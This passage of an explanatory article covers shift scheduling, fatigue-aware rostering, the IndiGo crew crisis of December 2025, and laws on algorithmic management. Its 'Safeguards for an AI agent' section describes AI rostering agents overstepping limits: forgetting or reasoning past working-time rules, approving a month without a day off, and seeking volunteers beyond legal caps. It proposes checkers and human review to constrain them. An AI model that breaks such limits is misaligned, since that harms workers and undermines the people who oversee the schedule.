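With a cap of eight hours, the simplex method gives eight hours each to five people and none to the other five. With a cap of four, all ten have to work four hours. With a cap of three, overtime can cover only 30 of the 40 hours, so the employer has to hire. A minimum rest works in the same way. If $e_{i,k}$ is the time at which person $i$'s shift number $k$ ends and $s_{i,k+1}$ is the start of the next one, the rule is

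$$s_{i,k+1} - e_{i,k} \ge 11$$

A rising penalty makes each extra hour for the same person count more than the last. The solver minimizes

$$45\sum_i x_i + \lambda\sum_i x_i^2$$

plus the cost of any new worker. With $\lambda$ at $1, sharing the overtime evenly scores 1,960, which beats hiring. With $\lambda$ at $2, it scores 2,120, and the solver hires. The square matters, because a flat penalty of $3 per overtime hour would add $120 to every way of splitting the hours, so two people could still end up with all of them.

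To reserve slack, the employer can require a plan that still works if any one person is away all week. With $n$ workers and a cap of $H$ overtime hours each, that means

$$(n-1)(40+H) \ge 440$$

If $H$ is 8, ten workers fail this test, because the nine who remain can work at most 432 hours. Eleven workers pass, and if one of them falls ill, the other ten cover the gap with four hours of overtime each, which costs another $1,800 that week. A twelfth worker would remove that overtime, but the employer would pay $4,000 every week for the two new workers.

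The worst-off rule minimizes the heaviest load, $M$:

$$\text{minimize } M \quad \text{subject to } x_i \le M \text{ for every } i$$

This rule alone doesn't account for money. The planner would hire the eleventh worker at $2,000 or at $20,000, since hiring that worker brings $M$ down to zero at either price. With a budget of $1,900 for the extra work, it would give everyone four hours.

| Rule | Plan the solver selects | Cost to the employer | Assumed hidden cost |
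|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 hours (the original example) | 20 hours for each of two people | $1,800 | $1,600 |
| Cap of 8 hours | 8 hours for each of five people | $1,800 | $640 |
| Cap of 3 hours | An eleventh worker | $2,000 | none |
| Rising penalty, $\lambda$ = $1 | 4 hours for each of ten people | $1,800 | $320 |
| Rising penalty, $\lambda$ = $2 | An eleventh worker | $2,000 | none |
| Slack for one absence, cap of 8 hours | An eleventh worker | $2,000 | none if everyone comes |
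| Worst-off first, budget of $1,900 | 4 hours for each of ten people | $1,800 | $320 |

The worst-off rule is the only one of these that can easily handle people who tire at different rates. Suppose an hour of overtime is twice as tiring for one of the ten people, who has just finished a run of night shifts. If the solver equalizes tiredness instead of hours, that person works 2.1 hours and the others work 4.2. But if only one person has the certificate for a 12-hour job, $M$ cannot fall below 12, and the rule does nothing to stop others from working 12 hours too. The solver then needs a second step that lowers the next-heaviest load.

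A cap and a penalty work well together because the cap protects people even if someone sets the penalty too low, and the penalty spreads the load among people below the cap.

### Rosters that include fatigue

Overtime is easy to count but a poor measure of tiredness, so some researchers put a fatigue model inside the solver. *Nurse rostering with fatigue modelling* (Klyve, Senthooran and Wallace, 2022) applies the worst-off rule to predicted fatigue. It plans six weeks for 30 full-time nurses, using staffing levels from real rosters at a large intensive care unit in Melbourne.

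A solver cannot run a detailed sleep model on every possible roster, since one nurse's six weeks alone allow up to $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ combinations of shifts. The researchers therefore calculated the fatigue from short shift patterns in advance and stored the results in a table. The solver looked up each nurse's fatigue score for each day and tried to lower the highest one. The researchers then ran the full sleep model on the finished roster. In nine of 20 test cases, a nurse was noticeably more tired under the full model than the table had predicted, so the researchers had a temporary worker take over one to three shifts.

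The baseline roster did no more than meet Australian guidelines on working hours. Its highest fatigue score was about 6.7, on a scale that usually runs from −2 to 8. The new rosters lowered the highest score to an average of 5.6. Adding three nurses lowered it only to 5.3, so most of the predicted improvement came from rearranging the shifts.

Part of that gain may reflect an easy baseline, because the solver produced the first roster without factoring in fatigue. Klyve and colleagues did not compare their results with the rosters the Melbourne unit used.

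The new rosters also divided night shifts very unequally. Among nurses who are neither morning nor evening types, those who need about five hours of sleep worked 12.5 nights on average over six weeks, while those who need about nine worked 2.6. The researchers consider this fair because it evens out tiredness rather than night shifts, but a short sleeper who wants evenings with family may disagree. The researchers invented the sleep needs because collecting such data from real nurses would have been complicated and controversial. If a hospital did ask, nurses would have a reason to say they need nine hours, since that would mean fewer night shifts.

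*A Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Nurse Scheduling Problem considering the Fatigue Factor* (Amindoust, Asadpour and Shirmohammadi, 2021) used a better baseline, the handmade schedule of a COVID-19 ward with 14 nurses in Isfahan, Iran. The program could change the number of nurses on each shift and add breaks. Over one month, its schedule cost about €41 (0.09%) more than the handmade one, and its daily fatigue scores totaled about 7% less.

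Almost two-thirds of that reduction came in the last four days of the month, when the program scheduled 43 nurse-shifts and the manual schedule had only 34. The program had moved staff to days when the ward was short-staffed. But it minimized the nurses' total fatigue, so an individual nurse could have become more tired even though the total fell by 7%.

Often a planner can only move fatigue from one person to another. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, three evening shifts in a row produce 0.7 hours of fatigue. Replacing the last evening with a night raises this to 8.3 hours, replacing the last two raises it to 17, and replacing all three raises it to 25. Each night adds about eight hours wherever it falls, so three nurses who work one night each have at least as much fatigue between them as one nurse who works three. Sharing the nights still helps if the aim is to protect the most tired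 nurse.

All of these gains are simulated. None of the three studies gave nurses the improved roster and then measured their sleep, errors or injuries. The randomized trial in Bergen did measure results, but it tested a simple rule against quick returns rather than a fatigue model.

### How airlines use fatigue models

Aviation has more experience with such models. An airline's software first links flights into trips that start and end at a pilot's home base, then assigns the trips to individual pilots. A fatigue model estimates when a pilot on each trip will be able to sleep and how alert the pilot will be at demanding moments, especially landing. The airline can forbid trips that score badly, penalize them in the software, or have a specialist review them. It can then compare the predictions with pilots' reports of fatigue and correct the model.

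International aviation standards recognize two approaches to managing crew fatigue. In one, the regulator sets fixed limits on flying, duty and rest. In the other, called fatigue risk management, the airline monitors the risk with its own data and shows the regulator that the risk is under control. A fatigue model is useful in both, since a trip can meet every fixed limit and still include a 04:00 landing after two short sleeps.

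Klyve and colleagues note that organizations mostly use sleep models to judge schedules after the fact and rarely build them into planning. The exceptions they list include shift plans for air traffic controllers and aircraft maintenance crews, which use simplified versions of a commercial fatigue model.

### How a legal maximum becomes the normal plan

A cap puts no penalty on values below it, so if longer duties save money, the cheapest plan will contain many duties at or near the limit, as with the five people who each work exactly eight hours of overtime.

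This leaves no room for delay. Suppose the law limits a pilot's night duty to ten hours, and an airline plans 100 night duties of nine hours and 50 minutes. If 30 of them run more than ten minutes late, the airline needs 30 replacement crews or has to cancel flights. Had it planned duties of nine hours, only delays of more than an hour would matter, and there might be five of those. The planner can build in this margin, $b$, with a limit of its own:

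$$\text{planned duty} \le H - b$$

The margin costs money every day, while a delay costs money only when it happens, so a planner that scores the roster before anything has gone wrong will count the margin's cost but not its benefit.

### IndiGo's cancellations in December 2025

IndiGo, which has more than 60% of India's domestic air travel market, shows what can happen when a limit changes and the rosters have no margin. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced new rules on pilots' duty and rest in January 2024. According to the official press release, reprinted by Manupatra, the rules limited duties that run into the night to ten hours, with at most eight hours of flying, and cut the maximum number of landings from six to two. They also required airlines to submit quarterly fatigue reports, under a policy that protects pilots who report.

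Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Cancellations & DGCA's FDTL Rules* explains that the pilot duty-time rules took effect in two phases. From July 1, 2025, pilots had to get 48 consecutive hours of rest a week instead of 36. Limits on night work followed on November 1, defining night as midnight to 06:00 and allowing no more than two night duties in a row.

IndiGo had almost two years to prepare. According to Magzter's *IndiGo scaled up ops but pilot count dipped*, the airline told the regulator in December 2024 that the changes would require about 3% more crew. Its pilot count instead fell 7%, from 5,463 to 5,085, between March and December 2025, while its winter schedule was 6% larger than its summer one.

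The forecast of 3% also turned out to be too low. A report on TaxTMI gives the number of captains IndiGo needed in October as 2,186. By the time of the regulator's review, it needed 2,422 and had 2,357, according to 100 Knots' *IndiGo's Massive Pilot Hiring Spree*. That is a rise of 11% in the requirement, though some of it may have come from the additional flights. The buffer, the share of captains beyond the number needed, was

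$$\frac{2357-2422}{2422} \approx -2.7\%$$

IndiGo was therefore short of captains before anyone fell ill or any flight ran late. News On AIR's *DGCA Reviews IndiGo After Major Flight Disruptions* (2025) reports that the airline admitted it had underestimated how many crew it would need.

Between December 3 and 5, 2025, IndiGo canceled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. *IndiGo Cancelled 5,689 Flights In December 2025, Affecting Over 9 Lakh Passengers* (Gajara, 2026) gives the government's figures for the full month.

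No lawful roster could cover the planned flights, so IndiGo needed more pilots, fewer flights or looser rules. It could not train pilots in a week, and the regulator loosened the rules first. Outlook India's *IndiGo Gets Breathing Room* reports that IndiGo could again count the night as ending at 05:00 and schedule up to six landings in it. The regulator also withdrew a rule that barred airlines from counting leave as weekly rest. A pilot who took two days off to move house could now return to work without further rest that week.

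The regulator said the relief was only meant to stabilize operations and did not weaken safety, and it asked pilots' unions to cooperate. But the rules existed to prevent fatigue, and relaxing them passed part of the shortage on to the pilots. The regulator also reduced the workload without cutting pilots' rest, by ordering IndiGo to cut its flights by 5%, or about 115 a day, DW reports.

In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, the civil aviation minister, Rammohan Naidu, told parliament that IndiGo had assured the government it was ready for the new rules. Naidu attributed the cancellations to disruptions in the airline's rostering, and said that the government had told IndiGo to add reserve crew and that other airlines were running smoothly. Those airlines were subject to the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the cancellations, although an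 airline with fewer night flights would have had less to change.

The regulator's inquiry reached a similar conclusion. It named "over-optimisation of operations" among the main causes, along with poor preparation for the rules and weaknesses in management and operational control, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). It found that trying to get the most out of crew, aircraft and the network had greatly reduced the buffers in the rosters. Pune Now's *IndiGo Operations Stabilize Following December Crisis* (2026) adds that IndiGo had designed rosters close to the maximum duty limits. The findings do not identify a particular program as a cause. People at the airline chose how many pilots to employ and how many flights to sell, and the Federation of Indian Pilots points to a long hiring freeze, according to Storyboard18 (2025).

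The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million. The exemptions ended on February 10, 2026, and News On AIR's *DGCA says temporary FDTL exemptions granted to IndiGo concludes* (2026) reports that the airline then had to comply in full. Singh (2026), in *DGCA Exemption for IndiGo on 'Pilot Rest Periods' Ends Today*, reports that IndiGo's crew buffer had risen from zero in December to 3% by then, though Pune Now's pilot numbers imply a larger buffer.

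### Safeguards for an AI agent

An AI agent that makes rosters could cause a similar failure on a smaller scale, and it could also forget the limits or talk itself out of them. The safest design lets the agent suggest changes but gives control of the roster to a separate, ordinary program, the checker. A change would pass through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a change, such as giving a nurse Saturday's night shift.
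2. The checker reads the nurse's recorded hours from payroll, which the agent cannot edit. It calculates the length of the week, the rest before and after the shift, and the number of days worked in a row.
3. If the change breaks no rule, the checker enters it in the roster.
4. If it breaks one, the checker rejects it and tells the agent which limit it exceeds and by how much.

The checker would catch every mistake that its rules and data cover. If someone had entered a limit on consecutive workdays, it would have stopped Luna from approving a month without a day off. But it cannot detect a second job or unrecorded work.

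Leave, contracts and limits should be in a database that the checker reads every time, not in notes that the agent has to remember to look up. An employee's approved holiday would then block any shift on those dates, even if the agent had forgotten the conversation about it.

No-contact hours need a similar barrier. The agent would send messages through a program that holds them until the worker's no-contact hours end. These hours have to follow each person's roster, because a message at 11 a.m. would wake a nurse who has worked all night. The program could let through messages about a short list of emergencies chosen by a person.

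The most important safeguard applies when no lawful plan exists. A solver that simply returns nothing gives the agent a reason to look for someone willing to break a limit. It is better to let the solver leave work uncovered while keeping the limits hard. If $R_s$ is the number of people shift $s$ requires and $y_{i,s}$ is 1 when person $i$ works it, the rule becomes

$$\sum_i y_{i,s} + u_s \ge R_s$$

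where $u_s$ is the number of people missing. The solver makes the total shortfall as small as possible, and the agent reports what remains. In the ten-worker team with a cap of eight hours, one absence leaves 432 lawful hours for 440 hours of work. The agent should tell a manager that the team is eight hours short and list the lawful options, such as a temporary worker for one shift or eight hours less work.

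When everyone is already at the limit, the planner should not ask the team who could stay longer, because any volunteer would have to exceed that limit. The person who agrees may be the one who most needs the money or is most afraid to refuse, and the manager would never learn that the team was too small. Asking for volunteers is reasonable only while someone can still take the work within the limits.

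People also have to review the plan, because no list of rules is complete. At a hospital in Japan, head nurses reviewed automatically generated schedules and pointed out unacceptable or unnatural elements. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes its model as "inherently incomplete" and proposes a tool that helps head nurses revise the schedule. Their revisions should go through the checker too.

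| Safeguard | What already exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checker | Solvers that enforce hard constraints | Making an agent's every roster change pass through one |
| Durable records | Payroll and leave databases | Giving the agent no way to edit or ignore them |
| No-contact hours | Software that delays messages | Linking the delay to each person's rest |
| Human review | Head nurses who revise generated schedules | A reviewer for each exception an agent wants to make |
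| Shortfall report | Solvers that can leave work uncovered | Barring the agent from seeking a volunteer beyond the limits |

Experiments with agents suggest that written instructions are not enough. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested manager agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 20 simulated projects with AI workers and simulated human ones. An agent that reasoned before each step scored 0.59 out of 1 for respecting constraints and 0.31 for achieving the project's goals. An agent that assigned all the work at the start scored higher on goals (0.50) but lower on constraints (0.48). Choosing actions at random scored 0.43 on constraints.

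The projects were tasks such as marketing campaigns and contract negotiations, not rosters, and newer models may do better. But Masters and colleagues also define hard constraints in a way that employers should avoid. In their framework, an agent that breaks one receives a large penalty, so a large enough reward could still make breaking it worthwhile. A checker that rejects any change that breaks a hard constraint prevents the agent from making that trade.

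At Andon Labs' shop, a fixed rule about reference checks stopped a doubtful hire that a reminder had not prevented.

### Cost, rigidity and exceptions

The safer plan for the ten workers costs $200 a week more than overtime. If each worker costs $50 an hour including benefits, that adds about 0.9% to the week's labor bill. But an employer that needs the extra hours for only one week may not find anyone at that price, and a small business may be unable to afford spare staff to cover every absence. It could share a pool of trained relief workers with other businesses or accept that it will sometimes close early.

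Slack can look expensive because employers count its cost every week but rarely count what it prevents. By the time Naidu spoke to parliament, IndiGo had refunded more than 7.5 billion rupees, over 30 times its later fine. The refunds were not all a loss, since the airline saved fuel on the flights it did not operate, and nobody has published what a larger reserve of pilots would have cost. But a roster score that includes only the crew's pay leaves out refunds on this scale.

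Strict limits can also cause harm, for example if a nurse has to leave a patient in the middle of an emergency because a shift has reached its maximum length. The checker can therefore reject any plan that exceeds the limit but let a nurse stay late in an emergency. It would then record the extra time and move the next shift so that the nurse still gets the full rest period. If shifts on one ward run late every week, the delays should no longer count as emergencies, and the ward needs more staff or longer handovers.

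Some workers will want exceptions. A nurse may like a quick return on Thursdays because it makes for a long weekend, and the researchers in Bergen advised against banning quick returns completely. A ward could plan at least 11 hours between shifts but let a nurse ask for a shorter gap, with a firm minimum of nine hours. Any legal minimum would still apply.

The request for an exception should come from the nurse, not from an agent with a gap to fill. Someone whose bonus does not depend on labor costs should decide it. That person would need to see the nurse's recent hours and what the exception would mean for colleagues and patients. Approval should expire after a few months, so the nurse can change their mind without withdrawing a promise.

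## Laws, contracts and the power to refuse

An employer that adds a cap to its scheduler can remove it when orders rise. Laws and union contracts make this harder. They can limit what a planner may do, make the employer pay for a harmful choice, require the employer to disclose it, or protect workers who refuse.

The ten-worker team that must cover 40 extra hours shows how each approach affects a planner that counts only cost. At the start, overtime costs $1,800, an eleventh worker costs $2,000, and nobody may work more than 20 hours of overtime.

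| New rule | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Limit: at most 8 hours of overtime per person | At least five people share the overtime |
| Price: the employer owes a further $6 per overtime hour | Overtime costs $2,040, so the planner hires |
| Disclosure: the employer must publish each person's overtime | None, until a manager, union or inspector reacts |
| Refusal: workers may decline overtime without a penalty | The planner must hire if only one person agrees, but if two agree, each can still work 20 extra hours |

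### Limits on drivers' hours

Hours-of-service rules limit how long a driver may work before resting. Most American truck drivers have had to record their hours electronically since December 2017, which makes the limits harder to evade. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers broke the hours rules less often afterwards. But crashes did not fall, and inspectors more often caught drivers from small companies driving unsafely. If the working day has a fixed end and the delivery time stays the same, a driver has a reason to speed.

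Federal limits cover many American intercity coach drivers but generally not the drivers of public transit agencies. The Federal Transit Administration asked for comments on possible national limits in 2023. Without them, a city bus driver's longest day depends on state rules, the agency and the labor agreement. In Britain, local bus drivers normally get ten hours of rest between working days, but an operator can cut this to eight and a half hours up to three times a week. A solver that applies only these limits can lawfully schedule quick returns. Regulators have little evidence for choosing an exact limit, since the study of five American transit agencies found no clear point at which collisions increase.

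### A price on late changes

Several American cities and one state passed fair-workweek laws between 2015 and 2023. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that these laws generally require employers to publish schedules two weeks ahead, pay workers a premium for later changes, and offer open shifts to current staff before hiring.

A flat premium for cutting hours at short notice deters small cuts better than large ones. In New York City, a fast-food employer that cuts a worker's hours with less than a day's notice owes the worker $75. Sending someone who earns $20 an hour home two hours early saves $40 in wages, so the employer loses $35. Canceling the same worker's eight-hour shift saves $160 in wages, so the employer still saves $85 after paying the premium.

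Adding hours at the last minute costs the employer only $15. A planner that could once schedule too many people and send some home now does better by scheduling too few and asking them to stay longer. Workers then have fewer canceled shifts but also fewer hours they can count on.

The best evidence on these laws comes from comparing covered workers with similar workers who aren't covered, before and after a law takes effect. Elizabeth Ananat, Anna Gassman-Pines and John Fitz-Henley made this comparison using daily reports from parents of young children in Emeryville, California. Under the law, parents had more predictable schedules and slept better. They worked fewer but longer days, with about the same total hours. In Seattle, Harknett, Schneider and Véronique Irwin also found more predictable schedules, better sleep and greater well-being. Lynn and colleagues describe the wider evidence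 as mixed.

Enforcement can be expensive for employers. In December 2025, Starbucks agreed to pay about $39 million to settle New York City's claims that the company had broken the city's scheduling law. Most of the money was to go to more than 15,000 workers.

### Written quotas and a nurse's right to go home

California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to describe each quota in writing, along with the consequences of missing it. The law bans quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet, and it lets workers ask for records of their own speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

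A written quota gives workers a number to check. In the earlier example, a picker who took 12 seconds per item had to pick 300 items an hour, which left no time for pauses. Without the written number, the picker could describe the pressure but would find it harder to prove.

In June 2024, California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas. The state's labor commissioner said that comparing workers with their peers was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to address. If a ranking did not count as a quota, an employer could keep raising the pace without writing down a number. The fine does not show whether the law has slowed the work or prevented injuries.

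More than a dozen American states restrict mandatory overtime for nurses, usually with exceptions for emergencies. Sung-Heui Bae and Jangho Yoon (2014) estimated that these restrictions reduced the share of nurses working mandatory overtime by 3.9 percentage points, and that limits on consecutive hours reduced the share working more than 40 hours a week by 11.5 points. The two figures measure different outcomes, so they do not show which rule is stronger. But only a limit on hours can stop a nurse from volunteering for a 60-hour week.

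### How scheduling law became software settings

Many employers rely on their scheduling software to comply with fair-workweek laws. Lynn and colleagues looked at the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 32 advertised features for complying with labor law, and 23 of those mentioned specific fair-workweek provisions. They also interviewed eight regulators, six lawyers who defend employers, four worker advocates, seven managers and 13 workers between November 2022 and August 2023. The interviews include several examples of legal requirements that became much less effective once they were turned into software settings.

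| What the law requires | What the software offered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a late change, in Seattle after a one-on-one conversation | A box to check | Workers told a regulator that nobody had sat down with them |
| Premium pay for staying more than 15 minutes late | A first screen that offered only to waive the pay | Workers had to decline before they could see the option to accept the pay |
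| A premium unless the worker asked for the change | A menu of reasons | Some managers chose a reason that avoided the payment |
| At least 9 to 11 hours between shifts | In one manager's software, a small triangle for gaps under eight hours | The manager sometimes overlooked it, and nothing blocked the shift |
| A good-faith estimate of each worker's usual hours | A record of the estimate | No rule defined how far actual hours could differ from it |

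The manager who overlooked the warning triangle wished the software would display an error and reject the shift. In a planner's terms, she wanted a hard constraint instead of a warning. But a hard constraint would still have enforced the wrong limit unless someone had also changed the limit from eight hours.

Some of these failures began with unclear rules, before anyone wrote the code. Employers' lawyers complained that official guidance covered the easy cases and left programmers to guess at the rest. For instance, the rule about offering shifts to current staff before hiring involves both hiring and scheduling, which are often separate parts of the software. Regulators sometimes left rules vague on purpose because they feared that employers would use precise instructions to find loopholes.

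Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different rules. A program can check a minimum rest period only if the rule gives an exact number. Deciding whether a tired worker freely agreed to stay late takes a person's judgment, which a more detailed checkbox can't replace.

Software companies also have little reason to adapt a product to one city. One regulator doubted that any would write special code if a place the size of Hoboken, New Jersey, passed its own rules. Other companies promised more than their products delivered. A regulator recalled a franchise owner who cried on the phone after using software the head office had recommended and receiving more violations than ever.

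Daily work weakened the rules further. A fast-food manager with a line of customers is unlikely to take someone off the counter to record consent, so the consent may come after the extra work instead of before it. One worker got a shift by asking for it in the manager's office, although about 15 colleagues had already applied for it in the app. An inspector who looked only at the app would not see why he was chosen.

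Some managers offered workers premium pay to stay late, which one regulator considered the opposite of what the law intended. This is less clearly a failure, because a worker who is free to go home and prefers the money is better off, and the employer's accounts now include a cost that used to be hidden. The premium fails to protect workers only if they cannot safely refuse.

Investigators then had to work with poor records. Schedules did not match timesheets, names had typos, and many entries had no time stamp. Some agencies employed data specialists, while others had to sort through files by hand or estimate violations from a sample. Lynn and colleagues did not interview software companies, and 38 interviews cannot show how common each problem is. But the failures would be hard to find without interviews, because the records often looked compliant.

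### Which workers the European rules cover

In the European Union, a worker's protection depends on the type of contract and the type of software.

| EU rule | Who it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working Time Directive | Employees | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data a company uses | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital labor platforms | National laws due by December 2; most countries late |
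| AI Act | People whom employers manage with high-risk AI | In force, but the EU has delayed the high-risk duties |
| Quality Jobs Act | Probably employees in general | No published proposal yet |

The Working Time Directive gives employees 11 hours of rest a day and limits the average working week to 48 hours. It also contains a little-used principle that employers should adapt work to the worker. Helme argues that this principle could restrict software that sets schedules and work rates without regard to human needs. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the principle, so its practical effect is uncertain.

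The Platform Work Directive goes much further for people who get their work through apps. If a platform controls their work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must explain their automated systems, and only a person may suspend or dismiss a worker, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Workers can also contest significant decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

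The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to covering fatigue and speeding. But it applies only to platform workers with an employment relationship, so it doesn't protect couriers who are genuinely self-employed.

Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by December 1, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a courier in Berlin generally cannot sue a platform for breaking it until Germany has changed its own law.

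The AI Act covers conventional workplaces too. It classifies some employment systems as high-risk, including AI that assigns tasks based on a person's behavior or traits, and requires human oversight and transparency. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the Act does not cover systems outside its definition of AI. An ordinary scheduling program with fixed rules may therefore fall outside the Act, even though the quick returns it assigns are just as tiring.

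The GDPR restricts certain fully automated decisions and the use of personal data. But as Aloisi and De Stefano note, a system can protect privacy and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. For example, a roster with six night shifts in a row may contain no more personal data than one with better-spaced shifts.

The Quality Jobs Act could fill some of these gaps. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the Commission promised a legislative act but made it depend on consultations with unions and employers. The Commission opened the second round in July 2026, with algorithmic management as one of five topics. Pape (2026) writes in *Towards a quality jobs act* that it was then unclear whether all five would lead to new measures. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon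 o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reports that publication is expected on December 15 and that unions already want the text reworked. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it cannot change anyone's shifts soon.

New South Wales, in Australia, uses workplace safety law instead. Its law on digital work systems, which the state government introduced as a bill in November 2025, makes businesses responsible for the health risks of work that software assigns. They must consider whether a system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or excessive surveillance. The law covers simple programs as well as AI, and contractors as well as employees. But someone still has to turn "excessive" into numerical limits on pace, rest and hours that a solver can use.

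### When a worker can really refuse

Workers can safely refuse a shift only if they won't lose later shifts, their rating or income they need. EU law gives employees with unpredictable schedules the right to turn down work that falls outside agreed hours or comes without reasonable notice, and employers may not punish them for it. But it is hard to prove that a lack of shifts the next month is a punishment.

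In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalized workers who missed shifts. Simet and Bacciarelli write that these workers lost access to later shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. The system could penalize them without anyone ordering retaliation, because a ranking that counts every absence and ignores the reason gives a sick courier the same score as an unreliable one.

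Fear can be enough to stop people from refusing. Simet and Bacciarelli describe Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because declining could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. In the organization's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of these people were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers who win an appeal still lose income for the weeks they were without work unless the platform has to replace it.

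Poverty makes it hard for workers to refuse an order, even when the road is icy and the platform applies no penalty for refusing. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. More than half had gone an entire day without a proper meal at least once in the previous year because they lacked money.

A regulator could test whether workers can safely refuse requests by comparing the later shift offers and pay of those who declined with those of similar workers who accepted. If those who refused get fewer hours over the next month, the right to refuse does not protect them, even if it is written into the app's terms. The comparison should cover only requests that workers had a right to refuse, since a manager may have good reason to rely less on people who skip shifts they had agreed to work.

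### Contracts and consultation

Refusing is safer when a whole workforce has negotiated the terms in advance. At New York's transit agency, one group of bus employees has negotiated overtime caps and another has not, although both use the same software. A driver in the first group doesn't have to argue with a manager about a tenth hour of overtime, because the contract rules it out.

Some American union contracts now address automated management directly. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Equitable Growth, 2026) presents a survey of unionized workers about their experience with these provisions. Members can report whether a clause works in practice, but a survey of people who have contracts cannot show how the same employers would have treated them without one.

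Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports an OECD experiment in which workers at three German manufacturing firms helped design a simulated algorithmic management system. The system's settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, the elected body that represents staff, agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

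The experiment's result rests on participants' judgment of a simulation, not on measured output, so Aloisi and De Stefano go too far in citing it as evidence that consultation preserved productivity. German works councils also have unusual power. Employers need their agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff, so managers have more reason to compromise than in countries where they only have to listen before proceeding.

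A much larger field experiment measured actual injuries, though it did not involve scheduling software. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* describes how researchers encouraged managers and workers at 12,761 small and medium-sized firms to cooperate on safety. Accidents became rarer and less severe, and the firms did not need more workers. The effect was stronger where few workers left and firms faced little competition, so warehouses with high turnover and delivery companies that compete heavily on price might gain less.

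The union body TUAC reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms in the OECD's survey say they consult workers about algorithmic management tools, but that these firms mainly ask managers.

### Who is responsible when an AI agent hires someone

Managers in the OECD survey most often reported concern about unclear accountability for wrong decisions. Accountability is fairly clear in the shop run by Luna, because Andon Labs employs the staff and so is responsible for their hours and pay, even if nobody at the company saw the roster.

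The situation is less clear on RentAHuman, where agents hire strangers for single tasks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, notes that an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued. The other party to the contract might be the agent's developer, the owner of the account or the platform.

The contract may be easier to establish than to enforce. Under a model law that nearly all American states have adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The account owner, who chose to use the agent and receives the result, is the natural party to hold to that contract. California has also barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense in court that it acted autonomously. But a worker still has to find out who owns the account, and that person may live in another country.

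It is harder to decide whether the worker is an employee, with a minimum wage and a right to rest. According to the commentary, detailed instructions make employment more likely, because courts look at how much control the hiring party has. An agent may specify a task down to the angle of a photograph. But a job that lasts 20 minutes and never recurs looks more like a single purchase. Courts disagree even about Uber's drivers, who may work for the same company for years. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they are workers entitled to the minimum wage, while an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

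An agent can also divide a harmful plan into errands that each seem harmless. One person notes when someone leaves a building, another photographs an address and a third records a parked car. Together they have helped a stalker without knowing it. Dividing work can also hide overwork, since five agents could each give the same person a reasonable two-hour task on the same night. A platform could prevent some of this by requiring a named person or company behind every agent and by keeping a record of each worker's total hours. An inspector could start with that name and record, though neither would settle who counts as the employer.

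Subcontracting already causes a similar problem without AI agents. In German food delivery, some couriers work for a subcontractor while the platform's app directs them. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make platforms employ couriers directly. The company that sets the delivery times would then also be responsible for rest and sick pay.

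### What employers object to

The simplest objection is cost. A store that pays premiums for late changes and keeps spare staff has higher expenses than a competitor outside the city limits. This is a fair concern for a small franchise with thin margins. But without such rules, workers bear the losses when the store's forecasts are wrong. A premium also rewards employers that plan better, and the Gap experiment suggests that steadier schedules can increase sales.

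Rules can also block changes that workers want. A lawyer told Lynn and colleagues about workers who ask to leave early and still receive pay for the full shift. The software might record this as a change by the employer and charge the employer a premium for doing the worker a favor. Exempting changes that workers request solves that problem but gives managers a reason to label their own changes as requests. A message that the worker sends from their own phone, before the manager proposes anything, would be better evidence of a request than a menu selection at the time clock.

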